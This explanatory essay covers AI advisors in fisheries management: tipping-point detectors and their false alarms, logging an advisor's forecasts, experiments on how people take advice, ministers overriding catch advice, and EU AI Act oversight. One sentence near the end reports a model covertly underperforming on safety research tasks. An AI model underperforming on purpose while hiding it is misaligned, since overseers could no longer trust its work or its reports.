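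The result is encouraging, but it comes from one treated lake where the researchers controlled the nutrients. They could stop the supply at once, whereas a lake below farmland may keep receiving nutrients for years. Pace makes a similar point in *Scientists develop method to warn of toxic algae blooms before they develop* (2016). The method can help where people can quickly cut nutrients or treat the algae, but reducing nutrients from the start would be better.

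The researchers also had far more data than fisheries managers do. *Time scale of resilience loss* describes about 34,000 measurements, taken every five minutes for 119 days. If the correlation between consecutive yearly surveys of a fish stock rose from 0.4 in one 20-year period to 0.7 in the next, the sampling error in that 0.3 increase would be about 0.26. Even 40 years of surveys would therefore give only weak evidence of the change.

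Measurements from many places may partly make up for a short record. In *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017) found that the way conditions varied across the fertilized lake changed before the bloom, which gave a warning. They found no such change in the unfertilized lake. A trawl survey also samples many places each year, though the fish move between them.

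### Can deep learning do better?

Researchers have trained neural networks on thousands of simulated examples to recognize an approaching tipping point. Bury and colleagues introduced one in 2021. Co-author Chris Bauch says in the University of Waterloo's *Applied mathematicians using artificial intelligence to reveal climate-change tipping points* that it is more accurate than existing approaches and can indicate what kind of state lies beyond the tipping point. Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues introduced another, EWSNet, in *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions* (2022), and reported that it reliably predicted known transitions in real systems.

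Testing a detector only on known transitions is incomplete, because one that always raised an alarm would get them all right. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested EWSNet and older methods on plankton records from nine lakes. Of these series, 44 led to an abrupt transition of the relevant kind and 242 did not. Three of the researchers had helped develop EWSNet. The table compares the best all-round older indicator with two versions of EWSNet, one trained on rescaled data and the other on data that was not rescaled.

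| Detector | Data | Transitions missed | False alarms where none occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWSNet, not rescaled | Monthly | 8% | 80% |
| EWSNet, not rescaled | Yearly | 12% | 94% |
| EWSNet, rescaled | Monthly | 88% | 23% |
| EWSNet, rescaled | Yearly | 92% | 3% |
| Best all-round indicator | Monthly | 38% | 51% |
| Best all-round indicator | Yearly | 30% | 48% |

Neither version of EWSNet was much better than chance. One raised alarms almost everywhere, and the other rarely raised any. The team did not adapt EWSNet to each lake, though doing so might have improved it. They also identified the transitions from the observations alone, so some of their classifications may be wrong. But they chose data-processing methods that favored correct warnings in the lakes that did change, so the older methods had a relatively easy test.

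False alarms matter even more when real transitions are rare. Suppose that 5 of 100 lakes are approaching a tipping point. At the first version's monthly rates, EWSNet would warn of about 5 real transitions and raise 76 false alarms, so only about 6% of its warnings would be right.

Whether such a warning is useful depends on the response. If closing a fishery costs 10 million dollars and would prevent a loss of 100 million, closure is worthwhile only when the chance of collapse exceeds 10%. A 6% chance would not justify closure, but it would justify a quota cut that cost 2 million and prevented half the loss, since that is worthwhile at any chance above 4%. Du Plessis and colleagues point out that if a precaution costs nothing, managers should take it without waiting for a warning.

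In *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points*, Zhuge, Li and Chen (2025) trained a newer detector to predict when a system will tip, including from measurements taken at irregular intervals. In their October 2026 review, Du Plessis and colleagues still consider deep-learning detectors prone to false alarms on systems unlike their training examples. Some detectors put the probability of tipping at 100% well in advance, which is hard to interpret when people could still reduce the pressure on the system.

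### What to log for an AI advisor

Managers can learn much more from an advisor's record if they decide what to keep before they start using the advisor. They should save each forecast before the outcome is known, along with its range, its deadline and the version of the program that produced it. Without a deadline, nobody can show that a forecast of a stock's collapse was wrong.

Old long-range forecasts are worth keeping after newer ones replace them. Suppose an advisor receives the correct stock size every year and forecasts no change, but the stock falls by 10% each year. Each one-year forecast is only slightly too high, so with a survey error of 30%, it would take 33 years for the average miss to exceed twice its standard error. If the advisor had forecast in the first year that the stock would stay level, the growing gap between that forecast and the survey results would be clear after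 about eight surveys.

The log must also include the catch the advisor recommended, the limit managers set and the catch the fleet took. If the advisor recommended 10,000 tonnes and the fleet took 14,000, a decline in the stock is weak evidence against the recommendation. Each forecast should include the assumed catch, so that managers can tell a wrong prediction about the fish from a wrong assumption about the fleet.

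It is also useful to record how similar conditions are to those in the advisor's data or training. Suppose that 18 forecasts in familiar conditions miss by 10% on average, and two in unfamiliar conditions miss by 60%. The overall average is only 15%, which hides the large errors in unfamiliar conditions. Managers should record the similarity when the advisor gives its forecast, because after a forecast fails, people may be tempted to call the conditions unusual.

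Finally, the log should compare outcomes with the fishery's goals, such as catch, income and a target stock size. In Boettiger's simulation, the manager's forecasts seemed to come true while the fleet overfished. A log that also tracked goals would show that the stock and catch stayed low. If the fishery had once produced much more, that would be a reason to question the advice, even though no forecast had clearly failed.

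## Can the people in charge recognize bad advice?

Monitoring helps only if someone responds to it, and a manager who overrules an advisor may also be wrong. In one series of experiments, people badly overused simulated fisheries and pastures even though no one was competing with them. In a 2026 experiment with AI advice, about two-thirds of the recommendations that people overrode were correct. Under European law, human overseers are still expected to notice when certain AI systems go wrong. A program that advises on fishing quotas would probably fall outside that law, and its worst errors could take years to appear.

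### How well do people manage a resource without rivals?

A common explanation for overfishing is the tragedy of the commons, in which each crew gains from catching more while all the crews fishing the stock share the loss. In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* (1998), Erling Moxnes tested whether people would manage a fishery well without that problem. Each of the 83 participants, most of them from Norway's fisheries sector, had sole rights to their own copy of a simulated stock that nobody had fished before. On average, they built 60% too much fishing capacity and reduced the stock to 15% below its best level.

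Moxnes suggests the likely explanation is that people misjudge feedback. For instance, an owner who buys boats while a new fish stock is plentiful still has those boats after fishing has reduced the stock.

People did much worse when the resource was already depleted. In *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource*, Moxnes asked 48 participants to set yearly quotas for reindeer in a Norwegian county where the animals had overgrazed the lichen they eat. All 48 allowed too much grazing. On average they earned 29% of what the best policy would have produced, and half earned less than 10%.

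Participants who received exact figures for how fast lichen regrows earned 43% of the possible income, compared with about 15% for the others. A detailed description of how the lichen changes over time had no significant effect. Moxnes concluded that most participants thought in static terms, and that the regrowth figures would probably have helped less if they had been very uncertain, as they usually are for fish.

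### Would good advice have helped?

Real managers have advisors, but these participants had none. Moxnes (2009), in *Are advice adhered to?*, therefore gave people managing a simulated pasture two conflicting recommendations. They started with 1,850 reindeer and lichen 24.4 millimeters thick, and their goal was to reach the largest herd the pasture could feed indefinitely. All measurements were perfect and nothing varied by chance.

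Participants could have worked out the answer from the past data they received. The lichen's growth in a year equals the change in its thickness plus what the reindeer ate:

$$
G_t = L_{t+1} - L_t + 0.004\,H_t
$$

*L* is the thickness in millimeters and *H* is the number of animals. In the last year of the record, 1,850 animals ate 7.4 mm and the lichen thinned by 2.5 mm, so it grew by 4.9 mm, enough to feed about 1,225 animals. The same calculation for earlier years shows that growth peaks at about 5 mm a year, when the lichen is about 30 mm thick. The best plan was to remove the whole herd for a year, bring back 1,056 animals in the second year, and keep 1,250 from the third year on.

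One advisor recommended this drastic cut, and the other recommended keeping 1,800 animals and watching what happened. Nobody told the participants which advice was better. The advisor who wanted the cut wrote to some participants as an activist who blamed the previous owner's greed, and to the rest as an analyst who explained that grazing had exceeded growth. 134 soldiers and students received advice, and 33 other students received none.

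| Case for removing the herd | Average herd in the first year | Average lichen in year 10 (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 1,701 | 12 |
| Activist | 1,240 | 25 |
| Analyst | 1,450 | 19 |
| Best plan, for comparison | 0 | 30 |

Advice improved the results, but only 8% of those who received it removed the whole herd. Moxnes estimates that another 29% moved toward the average of the two recommendations and that 56% were unaffected. Compromising was a poor strategy because even 900 animals were far too many for the first year. The scientists who assessed northern cod had similarly settled on a midpoint between two conflicting indices.

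The activist's advice worked better than the analyst's, although the activist gave no evidence about this pasture. The analyst's argument may have worked better on people who had studied such systems. After reading it, students who had taken 9 to 15 hours of introductory classes kept an average of 1,294 animals in the first year, compared with 1,582 for students who had not. The difference was not significant at the usual 5% level, and both herds were still too large.

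These experiments probably understate what a fisheries agency can do. The participants had one attempt, little time and no staff to analyze the data, and they had reason to distrust a stranger who recommended removing every animal. But the task was much simpler than managing a real stock. The results suggest that when a recommended cut seems too drastic to a manager, that impression is weak evidence against it.

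### How often do ministers override scientists?

European ministers now follow scientific advice more often than they used to. FishSec's *Joint briefing series recommendations on fishing opportunities* (2025) cites figures from the environmental law group ClientEarth for stocks that the European Union manages alone or shares with the United Kingdom. The share of total allowable catches (TACs) set above the advice for these stocks fell from 71% in 2016 to about a quarter in 2024. Among stocks with full assessments, ClientEarth's *Taking stock 2024* (2024) found that 94% of EU-only TACs followed the advice, compared with 73% of those shared with the UK.

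The UK's record of following scientific advice on catch limits has recently worsened. In *Assessing the sustainability of fisheries catch limits negotiated by the UK*, Gilmour and Bell (2026) compared the same 79 total allowable catches with scientific advice each year. The number in line with the advice rose from 26 in 2021 to 36 in 2024 and 2025, then fell to 31 for 2026. Of the rest for 2026, 46 were not in line with the advice and two could not be scored.

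A TAC that covers a different area from the scientific assessment can fail either because ministers set it above the advice or because fleets took more than scientists advised in at least two of the previous three years. A minister told the UK Parliament that the government's final negotiating position for 2026 exceeded the headline advice for 18 stocks, though that count may not cover the same negotiations.

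Compliance was lowest where scientists had the least data. Of the TACs with enough data for advice based on the maximum sustainable yield, 47% complied, compared with 15% of those with precautionary advice. Scientists give precautionary advice because data are limited, but limited data also make the advice easier to dispute.

Ministers make many of these decisions for reasons other than doubting the scientists. The UK's 18 stocks include severely depleted ones for which the TAC covers only bycatch, fish that crews catch while targeting another species. A zero limit on cod, for example, could stop boats from fishing for haddock in the same waters. As with the 1989 cod quota, a minister can accept the scientists' estimate and still choose a larger catch. That choice may harm the stock, but it does not show whether the minister can recognize a bad estimate.

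Exceeding scientific catch advice can seriously harm a stock. Several governments each set their own quota for Northeast Atlantic mackerel, and together their fleets caught an average of 39% more than scientists advised over 15 years. The Marine Stewardship Council's *Mackerel supplies under threat as new scientific advice recommends 77% cut* reports that the stock fell below a critical threshold and that scientists advised cutting the 2026 catch by 77%. In October 2026, World Fishing reported that the industry had welcomed an increase in the stock, so the stock may have improved since.

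Overfishing in the Northeast Atlantic has become less common as ministers have followed scientific advice more closely. According to a 2026 document from the Council of the EU, 67.5% of stocks were overfished in 2003 and 31% in 2024. The document attributes the improvement to TACs in line with scientific advice, limits on fishing effort and better monitoring, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the advice. But a 2025 analysis by Froese and others, cited by FishSec, found that 69% of the assessed stocks in the greater North Sea were still too small in 2022 to produce their maximum sustainable yield.

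### When can an override be right?

Ministers sometimes allow less fishing than scientists recommend. In October 2026, EU ministers raised the 2027 limit for central Baltic herring by 71% but kept it below the scientific advice, according to *EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict* (The Brussels Times, 2026). That margin will protect the stock if the assessment overestimates it, as many have. If the assessment is right, crews will lose some catch, but most of those fish will stay in the sea.

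Fishers can also notice what a survey misses. Newfoundland's inshore fishermen, for example, were right to doubt the cod assessment in 1986. But fishers have a financial interest in the quota, so their observations are most useful when scientists can check them, for instance by surveying a place where crews report finding fish.

How much people trust an advisor is a separate matter from whether the advisor is right. Crosman and Hayes (2025), in *'It builds on trust'*, surveyed 184 owners of Norwegian coastal boats that fish for cod or herring. Owners trusted fisheries management more if they thought its data were good, its managers meant well and its values matched their own. The survey did not test whether the owners were right about the data.

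The same factors were much less useful for predicting trust in the management of a new and controversial fishery for *Calanus*, a tiny crustacean. Norway's fishers may therefore not trust a new method, such as an AI advisor, just because they trust existing management.

### Do people notice when machine advice is wrong?

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. A manager who follows every recommendation avoids under-reliance but also accepts all the incorrect advice.

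*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI system that combined several types of data. Participants overrode the system's advice in 30.5% of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%.

The results imply that the advice was correct about 75% of the time, and that participants overrode about 28% of the correct recommendations and 39% of the incorrect ones. They therefore had some ability to tell the two apart. But because correct advice was three times as common, overriding did more harm than good. Participants responded appropriately in about 64% of trials, and would have done so in 75% if they had accepted every recommendation.

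With only an overall recommendation, participants responded appropriately in 61.8% of trials. Adding explanations raised this to 63.9%, and adding both explanations and a separate recommendation for each type of data raised it to 66.9%. Participants improved because they accepted more advice, not because they got better at telling good advice from bad.

An explanation that makes people more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether right or wrong, can become a problem if the advice gets worse. Suppose an explanation makes people 10 percentage points less likely to override any recommendation. They would respond appropriately in 5 more cases out of 100 if 75% of the advice is correct, but in 2 fewer if only 40% is correct. An explanation that helped managers for years could start to mislead them if a change in the fishery made the advice less accurate.

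To learn whether an advisor improves a manager's decisions, an agency needs to know what the manager would have done alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance when a person and an AI system already agree. Suppose a program recommends 10,000 tonnes and the manager approves it. If the manager had already written down 7,000, the advice changed the decision, but if the manager had written down 10,000, the agency can't tell whether the manager relied on the program. The paper also warns that a person's biases can compound an AI system's errors. In a fishery, a program that underestimated the need for a cut might seem sensible to a manager who made the same mistake.

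Fisheries managers also learn the results of their decisions late, which makes it hard to know which decision caused a bad result. If a survey finds too few cod in 2030, the cause might be the 2029 quota, a poor spawning year in 2026 or a change in the survey itself. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) uses a task closer to the managers' own. Participants played six games in which AI advisors made recommendations at each decision point, and the researchers examined how the outcome of one game affected the player's strategy in the next.

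In one version of the experiment, the advisors also stated how confident they were, and participants were asked how confident an advisor would have to be for them to accept its advice without evaluating the decision themselves. This threshold is useful only if the stated confidence is accurate, and yearly forecasts provide little evidence of that. An advisor that claims to be right 90% of the time but is right only 70% of the time still has a 15% chance of getting at least nine of its first ten yearly forecasts right. None of these studies of machine advice concerned an ecosystem, so the size of the effects may be different in a fishery.

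An advisor's effort may also depend on a task's purpose. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse on some work, with no indication of this in its output.

### What does the law ask of a human overseer?

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively (Article 14). Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and be able to override its output or stop it. Organizations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority (Article 26).

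The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses the Act lists as high-risk. An agency should check which date is in force.

Quota advice would probably not count as high-risk. The list covers areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and migration, but not fisheries or wildlife. A program for a dam might qualify if it served as a safety component in the supply of water or electricity. The Commission can add new uses within the listed areas, but adding fisheries management as a new area would require new legislation. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) point out in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that it is also unclear what information would lead the EU to change the list.

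If Article 14 did apply, an overseer could meet some of its requirements within a season, such as noticing a missing survey, a recommendation that jumps for no clear reason, or a stock outside the range of the program's training data. But if the recommended catches made the stock shrink by 10% a year, a typical survey would take about eight years to show it. The article requires overseers to be able to monitor the system, but not to catch every error, so an agency could comply with it and still follow bad advice for years.

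If the agency stopped the program, fishing would continue and someone would still have to set a catch limit. Repeating last year's limit might be just as dangerous. The power to override the program is therefore most useful when the agency already has a safer rule to fall back on.

Developers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents, including serious harm to the environment, once they establish that the system probably played a part. That could be very hard to establish when a fish stock declines. More than 30 years after northern cod collapsed, researchers still disagree about how much of the decline fishing caused.

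### Who is responsible when the advice fails?

Chapman and colleagues ask whether anyone is at fault when a program that learned by trial and error gives bad advice. After northern cod collapsed, reviewers could trace much of the overestimate of the stock to particular choices, such as the weight scientists gave to the 1986 survey. Reviewers have less to question in a neural network, but they could still examine who built the simulator, what the program was rewarded for and who approved its use.

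Private companies may end up helping to make those choices, such as what the simulated fishery includes and which goals count. Chapman and colleagues expect large technology companies to play a major role, because few agencies have the necessary expertise and computing power. Computing power may be less of an obstacle than they suggest. Alberta's walleye rules took under two hours to train on one graphics processor, though building a simulator that scientists trust is harder.

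Chapman and colleagues describe one method in which the program leaves a decision to a human expert when its uncertainty is high. This works only if the program's uncertainty rises when its advice gets worse and the expert would do better. EDM's forecast for the invented fish stock gave no warning after managers removed the predators for the first time, and Moxnes gives reason to doubt that an unaided expert would have done much better.

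Kolt and colleagues argue that checking by hand may not be enough when many institutions use the same AI system. Errors in salmon forecasts for separate rivers partly cancel out in the total, but only if they are independent. If every river's agency uses the same program and it makes the same 30% error everywhere, the total is also off by 30%. An overseer who sees only one river cannot tell that the error is shared. Kolt and colleagues suggest that automated oversight may become necessary, despite its own risks.

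They also want regulators to act before the evidence is complete if harm could spread quickly, because the harm from delay can multiply, while the losses from early action often only add up. This argument suits a fish stock near a threshold. It is weaker when early action means closing a fishery that supports whole towns, because a false alarm could also cause lasting harm.

In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) objects more broadly to laws that sort AI systems into fixed risk classes. A system that seems low-risk alone may be dangerous as part of a larger process, and developers may design products to avoid the stricter classes. For instance, a program that only counts fish could seem harmless, but a change in its errors could distort the stock assessment and then the quota. Paz proposes testing regulations in simulation and revising them as people respond. The working paper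 offers no measured cases. Fixed classes also have the advantage that developers can know their duties in advance.

Holding officials responsible is already difficult when all the advisors are human. In FISHBIO's *Government warned over flagship post-Brexit fisheries law*, Toby Perkins, who chairs the UK Parliament's Environmental Audit Committee, says a case brought by the conservation group Blue Marine showed that the Fisheries Act could not hold ministers to account for their decisions. With an AI advisor, ministers could also blame the developer. Officials who cannot check a recommended catch still choose the advisor, set its goals and decide how long to follow it, and the public can ask them to justify those decisions.
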